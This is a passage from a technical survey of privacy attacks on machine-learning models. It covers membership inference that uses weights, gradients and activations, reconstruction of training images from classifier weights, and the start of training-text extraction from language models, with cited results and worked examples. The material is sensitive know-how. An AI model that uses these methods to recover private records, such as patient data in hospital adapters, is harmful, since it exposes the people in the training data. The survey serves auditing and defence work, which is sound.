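Both sides can be right, since a positive result may show an owner that the model leaks even if it is too weak to prove anything about a named person. An owner can start with the ratio of the loss on new data to the loss on training data, which requires no reference models. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that LiRA succeeded more often as this ratio rose, and was much less successful where it was below 2. A low ratio is encouraging, but it is an average, so a few records could still be badly exposed. Only a formal guarantee such as differential privacy limits what untried attacks could achieve. LiRA and RMIA use only the model's outputs, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees gradients or activations may learn more.

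## What access to parameters and activations adds to membership inference

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute gradients and inspect activations, which LiRA and RMIA don't use. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues proved in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that, under one assumption about training, the best possible attack needs only the loss, so this extra information wouldn't improve it.

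### The argument that the loss is enough

Training is partly random, so the same records can produce many different sets of weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with weights θ depends only on the total loss over the training records:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ))

The temperature T sets how random the training is. Weights with a lower total loss are more likely, and weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

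To test a record (x, y), the attacker asks how probable the observed weights are if the training set included the record, and how probable if it didn't. Both probabilities contain the same factor for every other training record, so those factors cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is then

(τ(x) − ℓ(θ; x, y)) / T

where τ(x) is a kind of average loss on the record, taken over models that trained on the other records but not on this one. The weights affect the result only through the loss. The ideal attack therefore compares the loss with a separate threshold for each record. Nobody can compute τ(x) exactly, but reference models can estimate it, which is roughly what LiRA and RMIA use them for.

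The same paper contains a white-box attack that beats a simple loss attack. It compares the target's weights with weights trained on other data, and checks whether the difference points the way the candidate record would have pushed the weights. On a logistic regression that separates trucks from boats, the attack was right 57.0% of the time with 400 images, against 54.4% for a loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the loss attack used one threshold for all images. The method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

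In their critical review of membership inference, Jebreel and colleagues cite the proof as one reason to study only black-box attacks.

### Why the argument fails for ordinary training

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject the assumption about how trained weights are distributed. The assumption suits a training method that adds Gaussian noise to every step and shrinks the steps towards zero, but most developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of records and keeps the steps fairly large.

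Near the end of training, SGD moves around a minimum of the loss. Suri and colleagues use earlier results on this movement to derive a different distribution, in which the probability of θ also depends on its distance from the minimum, the gradient there, and how sharply the loss curves. Two sets of weights with the same loss can therefore have different probabilities, and an attacker who sees only the loss can't detect the difference.

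This derivation makes its own assumptions, namely that the loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum, that training has settled down, and that removing one record barely changes the curvature or the lowest loss. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold for large datasets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the records most at risk, like the patient with unusual symptoms in the LiRA example.

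The two proofs do not contradict each other, since they assume different models of training, and SGD is much closer to the second. But the second proof shows only that the best attack on an SGD-trained model uses the weights. Suri and colleagues say it remains unclear how much better this attack is than the best one that uses only outputs.

### The Inverse Hessian Attack

The Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) tests whether a model's final weights are closer to where training would have ended with the candidate record or without it. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the loss on the other training records has its minimum at 2.00. Adding the candidate would move the minimum to 2.10. If the trained weight is 2.08, it is closer to 2.10, which is evidence of membership but not proof, because SGD stops near a minimum and not exactly on it.

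The attacker can't observe either minimum but can calculate how far away each one is. On a quadratic loss, the distance is the gradient divided by the curvature. If the gradient from the other records is 0.4 and the curvature is 5, their minimum is 0.08 away. With the same gradient and a curvature of 0.5, it would be 0.8 away. A gradient alone therefore doesn't show how far a record would have moved the weights.

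In a network, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, H, with one entry for each pair of weights, and multiplying by its inverse takes the place of division. Without a penalty on large weights, the score is

score = ℓ/(1+μ) − (1/η) · ( ‖H⁻¹g‖²/n + 2 (H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g) )

Here ℓ is the candidate's loss, g is the gradient of that loss, and G is the gradient of the average loss on the other training records. The number of training records is n, the step size is η, and the momentum μ is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. The large bracket is n times the difference between two squared distances, from θ to the minimum with the candidate and from θ to the minimum without it. If θ is closer to the minimum with the candidate, the bracket is negative and the score rises. Most of the attack's power comes from this bracket. In one test, the bracket alone gave an AUC of 0.779,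 and adding the loss raised the AUC to 0.791.

IHA needs no reference models, but computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation and memory. Suri and colleagues' main network had two layers with 32 hidden units, or about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. Computing it took 43 minutes, compared with 192 minutes to train LiRA's reference models. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix was about as accurate, but it took 85 seconds per record, or almost a day for 1,000 records. The exact method is infeasible for networks with millions of weights, and Suri and colleagues call even the approximation impractical in most settings.

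They tested the attack on the network just described, which sorts shopping records into 100 categories, on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, and on a network with six hidden units that classifies photographs of clothing. LiRA used 127 reference models for each target.

| Data | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, LiRA | AUC, IHA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, IHA |
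|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Digits | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Clothing | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The gain on shopping records is large, while on images the two attacks are close. IHA also has a big advantage besides the weights, because computing G requires every other training record. To check whether this explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to two black-box attacks on a smaller set of shopping records. IHA reached an AUC of 0.791, and the two black-box attacks reached 0.737 and 0.633. However, ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra knowledge, so the two black-box attacks didn't make good use of it. The test supports a benefit from the weights but doesn't measure it cleanly.

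An attacker who knows only 90% of the other records does much worse. On the smaller set, IHA's AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.733, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 19.1% to 4.2%. With 80% of the records, the TPR was 1.6%, below LiRA's 2.8%. IHA also had a lower AUC than LiRA on a four-layer network, 0.691 compared with 0.843. Changing a constant that makes the Hessian safe to invert raised IHA's AUC to 0.768, with a higher TPR than LiRA at an FPR of 0.1%, but there is no known way to choose that constant in advance. Suri and colleagues present IHA as a tool for auditors, who can have the whole training set, and say they don't claim it is a better attack for adversaries.

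### Gradients and layer outputs

White-box attacks on neural networks predate this theory. In 2019, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr published one that passes a candidate record through the model, collects the activations, and computes the gradient of the record's loss. A second network learns from these values to tell members from non-members.

Later papers disagree about how much this helped. Suri and colleagues say that the attack was not significantly better than a black-box attack on the loss, and that the layers nearest the output were the most informative. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) say in *G-Drift MIA* that the attack significantly improved accuracy.

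Most of the signal came from the size of the gradient, as Nasr and colleagues noted. Training tends to make gradients small on members, but gradients also shrink as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, so their size largely repeats what the loss already shows. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient size alone on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Gradient size had an AUC of 0.81, as good as any attack tested, but at an FPR of 0.01% it found only 0.11% of members, compared with 0.55% for LiRA. IHA gets more information from gradients because it also uses their direction and the curvature of the loss.

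### Rebuilding the weights from candidate records

ImpMIA, Golbari and colleagues' own attack, also uses the direction of gradients but needs no Hessian. It relies on a result about classifiers that keep training after they have classified every training record correctly. A record's margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The theory predicts that the final weights, up to scale, will be a weighted sum of the margins' gradients on the training records:

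θ = Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i's margin with respect to the weights. The coefficient λᵢ should be positive only for records with the smallest margins, those closest to the boundary between two classes. The theory covers a restricted class of networks, and only experiments support its use on others.

Someone who holds the weights and a pool of candidates can turn this into an attack:

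1. Discard the candidates that the model misclassifies, since they are less likely to be members.
2. Compute the margin's gradient for each remaining candidate.
3. Search for the coefficients that best rebuild θ from these gradients, handling about 150,000 weights at a time.
4. Average each candidate's coefficient over these blocks, and treat a large average as a sign of membership.

A network usually has many more weights than there are candidates, so non-members' gradients can't easily substitute for members' gradients. However, a small coefficient is weak evidence that a candidate is a non-member, because members far from the decision boundary should also have small coefficients.

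LiRA's reference models work best when the attacker knows the training settings, has non-members from the same distribution as the members, and knows what share of the pool are members. Golbari and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time and then together on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, where LiRA used 256 reference models.

| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
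|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Non-members from the same distribution | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

At this FPR, LiRA led until all three were missing. In that hardest setting, ImpMIA also led on CIFAR-10, with 2.76% against LiRA's 0.55%, and on CIFAR-100, with 14.86% against 7.90%. The two attacks had about the same AUCs. ImpMIA's lead probably isn't explained by the fact that most non-members in this setting came from a different image collection, which could have made them easy to spot. When the researchers changed only the distribution, ImpMIA did slightly worse at this FPR.

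ImpMIA works best when the pool contains the whole training set. That could be true if a developer trained on an undisclosed part of a public dataset, but a hospital in a federation would rarely have a pool that includes every patient record the other hospitals trained on. Golbari and colleagues report that the attack stays competitive when the pool contains only 10% of the training set.

### Reading membership from a language model's activations

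*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) infers membership from a language model's activations. It runs a text through the model and averages each layer's activations over the text's tokens, which gives one vector per layer. It then trains a probe, a small classifier, on each layer's vectors, using texts known to be members or non-members. It reports the best layer's score on held-out texts.

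WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, has the flaw with dates described earlier, so simple rules that use only the texts, not the model, reach an AUC of 0.987. The probes reached 0.99. On a set of scientific papers with the same flaw, the probes scored 0.93 and the simple rules 0.684. Even this gap is weak evidence that the probes detect membership, because activations carry a lot of information about a text's content and could reveal its date better than simple rules can. Running the same probes on a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members would help to settle this.

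Another benchmark, Mimir, takes both members and non-members from the Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained. It then removes non-members that share too many word sequences with members. The lightest filter gives the fairest comparison because it changes the non-members least. With that filter and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the probes had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.60 on six of the seven types of text and 0.77 on computer code. Compared with the best earlier attack on each type, they ranged from 0.01 worse to 0.09 better. A stricter filter raised the AUC on medical papers from 0.58 to 0.98 with the same model and training data, because it made the non-members different from the members.

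Some of the remaining signal may be luck. With about 400 texts per test, chance alone moves an AUC by around 0.03, and picking the best of dozens of layers favours lucky results. Three repetitions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

G-Drift, the attack by Ranjan and colleagues, also measures how activations respond to a small change in the weights. It takes a question with its answer and records the loss, the model's raw score for the answer's first token, and the last layer's activations projected onto a random direction. It then takes one step that makes the answer less likely:

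θ′ = θ + η ∇ℓ(θ; x, y)

This is the usual training step with the sign reversed. The attack then records the same three values again and measures how far the activations moved. A logistic regression trained on known members and non-members turns the seven numbers into a membership score.

The AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.9998 over three models and three datasets, but the test was not fair. Ranjan and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to memorise the member facts. The non-members were either facts from after the models' original training or questions paired with wrong answers. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one without having trained on that question, so the classifier may partly detect truth or date rather than membership. Min-K% Prob, which needs only token probabilities, also scored between 0.82 and 0.90 here, far above its usual results on fair tests.

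The reversed step contributed little. With Llama 3.2, removing every measurement taken after it lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use a related idea. They train a small adapter on some records and measure how far the weights have to move. They treat membership only as a check on their method, and note that if a model has memorised its members, a simple test of the model's behaviour already separates them from non-members almost perfectly.

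### The base model as a free reference

Adapters give the attacker a more practical advantage. LoRA, the most widely used kind, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B, so the layer uses W + AB. Running the adapter also requires the base model, which is usually public. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model as a reference model, so the attacker doesn't have to train one.

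For the loss, the calculation is simple:

score(x) = ℓ_base(x) − ℓ_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose two medical questions both have a loss of 1.2 after fine-tuning, but the base model's loss was 1.3 on the first and 2.4 on the second. The second is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data because its loss fell much more. The base model serves the same purpose as LiRA's "out" models, though less exactly. Fine-tuning on medical questions also lowers the loss on questions the model hasn't seen, so the attacker looks for an unusually large drop.

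Ran and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three datasets and applied this correction to several attacks. They stopped training after three epochs, while the model still did well on new text, and drew members and non-members at random from the same data. The best attack was Min-K%++, a version of Min-K% Prob that compares each token's probability with the probabilities of all the other tokens the model could have chosen.

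| Fine-tuning data | Loss | Loss with base model | Min-K%++ | Min-K%++ with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.775 |

An attack using the size of the adapter's gradient reached an AUC of only 0.600 on the medical questions, no better than one using the loss. The strongest attack used neither gradients nor activations. Having the model helped because the attacker could read the full list of token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, and could run the base model on the same text. In a test on news articles, the base model was also generally a better reference than a model the researchers had fine-tuned on similar news.

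These results bear on the question the image experiments left open about hospital adapters. Training only a small set of added weights doesn't prevent leakage, even after only three passes over 8,000 medical questions. After ten passes, the best attacks on Llama 2 approached an AUC of 1. But Ran and colleagues tested only 512 non-members at a time, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%. Each adapter also came from a single dataset, and one merged from four cancer centres might reveal less about each record.

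### Which parties gain from the weights

White-box access has helped most when the attacker also had unusual knowledge of the data. In the best case, an owner auditing a small model with the complete training set found more than seven times as many members with IHA as with LiRA, but on images IHA found hardly more. Someone who downloads a classifier without knowing how it was trained, but has a pool of data containing its training set, can expect ImpMIA to achieve roughly two to five times LiRA's TPR at very low FPRs. For adapters, using the base model raised the best attack's AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. On fairly matched language-model data, activations have added less than 0.1 to the AUC, and sometimes nothing.

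A federated client has the weights, but it usually also has the knowledge LiRA used to beat ImpMIA, so for a small classifier it may do better to train reference models. However, this comparison leaves out the client's advantage of receiving a new set of weights in every round, because IHA, ImpMIA and LoRA-Leak each use only one final set.

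## Reconstructing training examples from a classifier's final weights

ImpMIA, the membership attack that rebuilds a model's weights from candidates' gradients, needs a pool of candidate records. An attacker without one can treat the training records as unknowns and solve for them. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this for small image classifiers. They recovered dozens of recognisable training images using only the final weights, which anyone who downloads a model also has.

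### Why weights can contain examples

Each training step depends on the weights at that moment, so it is hard to work backwards from the sum of all the steps. A theorem by Lyu and Li, and by Ji and Telgarsky, gives a simpler relation that holds at the end of training.

A classifier with weights θ and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, outputs a single number Φ(θ; x) for a record x, and the sign of that number is the predicted class. The network must be *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a factor c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are homogeneous if they have no connections that skip layers and no constant terms (biases) after the first layer.

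Once such a network classifies every training record correctly, training can lower the loss further just by scaling up the weights. The weights therefore keep growing, but their direction settles down. According to the theorem, which assumes infinitely small training steps, this direction approaches a stationary point of the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training record i

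The quantity yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the record's margin. Keeping the weights small while every margin is at least 1 amounts to making the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size, so this is called the maximum-margin problem. The standard way to solve it is to give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ, subtract λᵢ(yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) − 1) from the objective for each record, and set the derivative with respect to θ to zero. This yields the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

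θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 if yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) > 1

Here θ is the vector of all p weights, and the sum runs over the n training records. ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the output for record i with respect to the weights, and λᵢ measures how strongly record i constrains the solution. As in ImpMIA, only the records closest to the boundary, here those with a margin of exactly 1, can have a positive λᵢ. For all other records λᵢ is zero, so they add nothing to the sum and the attacker can't expect to recover them this way.

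The first condition gives p equations, one for each weight. If each of the n records has d values, there are n(d+1) unknowns, counting one multiplier per record. Haim and colleagues trained one network with about 4.1 million weights on 500 photographs of 3,072 values each, which gives about 1.5 million unknowns. Since there are more equations than unknowns, the weights might determine the photographs, but equations this complicated can still have many solutions.

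### Solving for the records

The attack searches for records that fit the equation:

1. Choose a number of guesses m that is at least twice the number of training records, for which an upper bound is enough. Fill the guesses with random noise, label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a random multiplier.
2. Compute how badly the guesses violate the equation, as ‖θ − Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ ∇Φ(θ; xⱼ)‖².
3. Add penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range.
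4. Adjust the guesses and multipliers by gradient descent to reduce the total, leaving θ fixed.
5. Repeat with other settings and collect all the results as candidates.

Surplus guesses do no harm, because their multipliers can shrink to zero or several guesses can converge on the same record.

Haim and colleagues attacked two networks, each with three fully connected layers and trained on 500 images. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other odd from even handwritten digits. They classified 77.6% of new photographs and 88.0% of new digits correctly. The best reconstructions were slightly noisy but clearly showed particular training images. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. A simpler attack, which searches for inputs that push the output as high or low as possible, produced only blurry class averages.

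The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers trained for a million passes over the data and started the first layer from unusually small weights, which made the reconstructions much better. They also picked the best reconstructions by comparing candidates with the true training images, which a real attacker doesn't have.

### A linear example

A linear classifier with two weights shows what the equation can and can't reveal. Let Φ(w; x) = w·x, so that the gradient for a record is the record itself and the KKT equation becomes w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Suppose that the training set has three records with two measurements each: (1, 0) labelled +1, (0, −1) labelled −1, and (3, 2) labelled +1. The maximum-margin solution is w = (1, 1), which gives margins of 1, 1 and 5. The multipliers are 1, 1 and 0:

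1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, −1) + 0·(3, 2) = (1, 1)

The attacker recovers the weighted sum (1, 1) but not the individual records. The third record does not affect w, so w reveals nothing about it. The other two are ambiguous because, for any number t, the records (1+t, −t) labelled +1 and (t, −1−t) labelled −1 have the same sum and the same margins. Setting t = 0 gives the true records, while t = 100 gives (101, −100) and (100, −101). A single record (½, ½) labelled +1, with a multiplier of 2, also fits.

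Outside knowledge narrows the possibilities. If the attacker knows that all measurements lie between −3 and 3, then t must lie between −3 and 2, which still leaves infinitely many pairs. If the attacker knows that only one record was on the margin, it can recover that record up to a scaling factor. In a neural network, each record affects the weights through many hidden units, so the attacker has many more equations to work with.

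### More classes and larger images

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to any number of classes by defining the margin as ImpMIA does. They trained two similar networks on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, one with two classes and one with ten. They counted a reconstruction as good if it scored above 0.4 against a training image on structural similarity, a standard measure on which identical images score 1. They found 40 good reconstructions with two classes and 101 with ten, and suggest that more classes put more records on a margin. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly.

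They also found a version that doesn't depend on the maximum-margin theorem. Many developers use weight decay, which adds a penalty (ω/2)‖θ‖² on large weights to the loss. When training reaches a minimum, the gradient of the total is zero, and rearranging gives

θ = −(1/ω) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ω is the strength of the penalty and ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of record i's loss with respect to the output. This has the same form as the KKT equation, with −ℓ′ᵢ/ω in place of λᵢyᵢ. It also applies to models that predict a number instead of a class. In experiments, the records that the model fitted worst were the easiest to reconstruct. With weight decay, the attack worked on networks with ordinary starting weights and on a small convolutional network, where the original attack had failed.

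A stronger penalty on large weights was one of the measures that made LiRA less successful in experiments by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues. But some strengths of the same penalty made reconstruction more successful, so an owner can't assume that a defence against one attack will help against the other.

Larger training sets are harder to reconstruct. Buzaglo and colleagues could recover all ten training images from a fairly narrow network, but with 500 images and two classes they recovered at most 8%, even from the widest network in that comparison. They still recovered some images from a network with 10,000 units per layer that had trained on 5,000 images. Their networks were all shallower than modern image classifiers, and none used the skip connections or randomly distorted training images that modern classifiers use.

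Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked a more common design. A developer with few images often uses a large public model to turn each image into an embedding (768 numbers in this paper), and trains only a small classifier, or head, on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues trained heads with one hidden layer of 500 units on 100 photographs of either food or animals and plants. Seven of the eight two-class models were more than 95% accurate on new images.

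The attack first solves the KKT equation for embeddings instead of images. For three of the four public models tested, it then searches for an image whose embedding points in the same direction as the recovered one. This second step takes about half an hour per image on a GPU, which is far too long to run on all 25,000 to 50,000 candidates from the first step. Oz and colleagues noticed that good candidates tend to cluster. In one test they grouped 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters and inverted only the averages of the 45 largest, which produced recognisable versions of training images without using the training set.

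Reconstruction quality depended on the public model. With DINO and ViT, many reconstructions closely resembled the originals. With CLIP, the researchers needed a separate image generator and the true embeddings to set the scale, and the reconstructions sometimes matched the originals only in the kind of object shown.

The attack worked before the head was overtrained. In one experiment, the number of good reconstructions levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new images kept improving until 10,000. In a separate test, the attack still recovered some embeddings from heads trained on 2,000 images. It struggled with linear heads, which may be because each weight gives one equation and linear heads have few weights. Reconstructing 100 images means solving for roughly 77,000 unknowns. For two classes, a linear head has about 770 weights, while the head with a hidden layer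 has about 385,000.

### An adversary who knows every record but one

A linear model is much easier to attack if the attacker already knows most of the data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an attacker who has the final weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and wants to reconstruct that one. They concede that this attacker is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that stops it also stops weaker attackers, and because differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

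For logistic regression and similar models, the attack is exact if training has reached the unique minimum of the loss. At that minimum, the gradients of all records sum to zero, so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the others. Logistic regression has one weight per measurement and usually an intercept, a constant added to the weighted sum. A record with measurements x has gradient r·x for the weights and r for the intercept, where r is the predicted probability minus the true label of 0 or 1. If the known gradients add up to (0.6, −0.2) for the weights and 0.2 for the intercept, the missing record's gradient is (−0.6, 0.2) for the weights and −0.2 for the intercept. Dividing the weight gradient by the intercept gradient gives x = (3, −1), and the label must be 1 because r is negative.

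For neural networks, Balle and colleagues train a second network to do the reconstruction. The attacker takes similar records, adds each in turn to the known data and trains a model on the result, which gives many pairs of a record and the weights it led to. A *reconstructor network* learns from these pairs to output the record from the weights, and the attacker then applies it to the released model's weights. The attack recovered recognisable images from classifiers of handwritten digits and from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 55,000 weights.

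Knowing the starting weights made these reconstructions much better, but knowing the order of the training records was unnecessary. A developer who fine-tunes a public model reveals the starting weights, and a federated client may receive them too. But the method assumes the adversary is missing only one record, and even if every hospital except one pooled its records, they would still be missing that hospital's whole dataset. The method is therefore more useful for auditing than for attacks, like the Inverse Hessian Attack. Balle and colleagues also found that differential privacy too weak to stop this adversary from inferring membership can still prevent accurate reconstruction, since reconstructing a whole image requires far more information than determining whether it was in the training set.

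### Many datasets for the same weights

Nothing guaranteed that Haim and colleagues' search had a unique solution, and they couldn't explain why it ended at real training images. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the solution is not unique if the attacker uses only the KKT equation and has no prior knowledge of the data, not even the valid pixel range.

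Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in its input as long as the same hidden units stay switched on. Suppose that two training records have the same label and activate the same units. The gradient is then linear in the record, apart from a constant, so

λ₁∇Φ(x₁) + λ₂∇Φ(x₂) = (λ₁ + λ₂)∇Φ(x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the two records weighted by their multipliers. An attacker can replace both records with x̄ and still satisfy the equation exactly. The reverse also works: one record can be split into two that lie on opposite sides of it, provided that both activate the same units and keep the same class.

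For a network with one hidden layer, the two halves of a split can be arbitrarily far apart if the training records don't span the whole space of possible inputs. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may be black in every image. That pixel then has no effect on the trained network's output, so two copies of a digit, one with the corner at +1,000 and the other at −1,000, fit the weights as well as the original does. Both copies have the same margin as the original, so knowing the margin wouldn't help the attacker reject them.

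Refael and colleagues tested whether real attacks end up at such false solutions. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the attacker's guesses at various distances from it. All runs satisfied the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. They then added a secret constant to every pixel of CIFAR-10 photographs before training a network on them. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed. Many results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the merging argument.

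Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, also found that solving the equation more closely did not always give a better reconstruction. When they ran the original attack on a network trained on 500 images, the violation of the equation kept falling, while the reconstructions first improved and then drifted away from the training images.

These results show that the original attack depends on prior knowledge, but this gives ordinary images little protection because an attacker already knows their pixel range. Refael and colleagues suggest secretly shifting the training data as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. Anyone who runs the model must also apply the same shift to new inputs, unless the owner builds it into the first layer's biases.

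They also conclude that better-trained networks are less vulnerable, because the guaranteed room for splitting records grows as the weights approach a maximum-margin solution. Haim and colleagues and Oz and colleagues, however, found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The results are compatible because the proof concerns the solutions open to an attacker without prior knowledge, while both attacks used some prior knowledge. The two experiments with points and shifted photographs vary the attacker's knowledge, not the length of training, so they don't show that longer training protects against an attacker who knows the pixel range.

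### When the records are identifiable

Shen and colleagues also prove that the KKT equations can determine every record on the margin for networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a power α. The equations do so if α is 3 or more, the records are independent and of length 1, and the hidden units are numerous and varied enough. If α is 2, the equations determine only a matrix of how the measurements vary together, similar to the one that FPLIER's server receives. If α is 1, the network is linear and the equations determine only the weighted sum of the records, as in the example with two weights.

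For α = 3, the number of units needed is at least d(d+1)/2, which is 210 for records with 20 measurements but about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 photographs. The condition on the units also excludes the corner-pixel example. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's weights are a combination of the margin records, so the units can be varied enough only if those records span the whole space. Merging two records into their average also fails, because the gradient of a cubic unit is a curved function of the record.

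In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) consider a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer. The attacker knows the first layer and the last layer's starting weights. The change in the last layer is a weighted sum of the hidden activations of all training records, not just those on a margin. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability an attacker who solves the reconstruction problem exactly will find a match for every training record, and each match will be closer to its record than any two training records are to each other.

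This guarantee assumes that the records have a known length and are all some distance apart, that each contributes a minimum amount to the weights, and that the hidden units use a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. The required width grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of records. If the records lie in an r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d in the bound.

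Tansley and colleagues' practical attack finds this subspace from the change in the first layer's weights, because without weight decay every update to that layer is a combination of training records. The corner-pixel solutions lie outside the subspace, so they are ruled out. On synthetic data, restricting the search to the subspace made reconstruction possible with about half the network width. They also reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs from ReLU networks with up to five layers, but only from training sets of 10 or 100 images.

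Kernel methods allow an even stronger guarantee. They predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training records, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) prove that for many common similarity functions k, an attacker needs only the model's outputs. An attacker who finds n records and coefficients that exactly reproduce the outputs at more than n(d+2) random points has found every training record, provided n is at least the true number of records. Here d is the number of values in each record. Reconstructing CIFAR-10 photographs with n = 500 would take about 1.5 million queries.

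| Result | Model | What the attacker uses | Main conditions | Can the attacker identify the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refael and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Final weights | Records don't span the space | No, false solutions can be arbitrarily far away |
| Shen and colleagues | Units of power 3 or more, one hidden layer | Final weights and the records' length | Enough varied units, independent records | Yes, those on the margin |
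| Tansley and colleagues | Random first layer, smooth bounded units | Starting and final weights, and the records' length | Very wide network, well-separated records | Yes, all of them approximately |
| Barzilai and colleagues | Kernel model | Outputs and the form of k | Distinct records, enough queries | Yes, all of them exactly |

The negative and positive results make different assumptions about the model, the data and the attacker, so they don't conflict. ReLU units make merging possible, and records that leave part of the space unused make distant splits possible. The positive results for neural networks use curved units and assume that the attacker already knows the records' length. All three positive results also assume that the attacker solves the equations exactly, but real searches often get stuck.

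None of these theorems covers an ordinary ReLU network attacked by someone who knows the valid range of the data, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments on small training sets. A hospital that trains a small head on a few hundred scans comes closest to the conditions in which the attacks in those experiments worked. Partners who train the head with the hospital also know the starting weights and how each scan is prepared, and they may see gradients during training.

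## Extracting training text from a language model's weights

The reconstruction attacks on image classifiers start from noise and adjust every pixel a little at a time. This doesn't work directly on text, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. But a language model generates text, so anyone who has its weights can prompt it and check whether it continues with text from its training data.

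### Discoverable and probabilistic extraction

The usual test is *discoverable extraction*. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, typically of 50 tokens each, and prompts the model with the prefix. The model generates a continuation by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

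One greedy continuation can miss text that the model has memorised. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The correct token was the most probable one for the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage. Sampling at each step from the 40 most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, has a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

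*Probabilistic extraction* measures this chance. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

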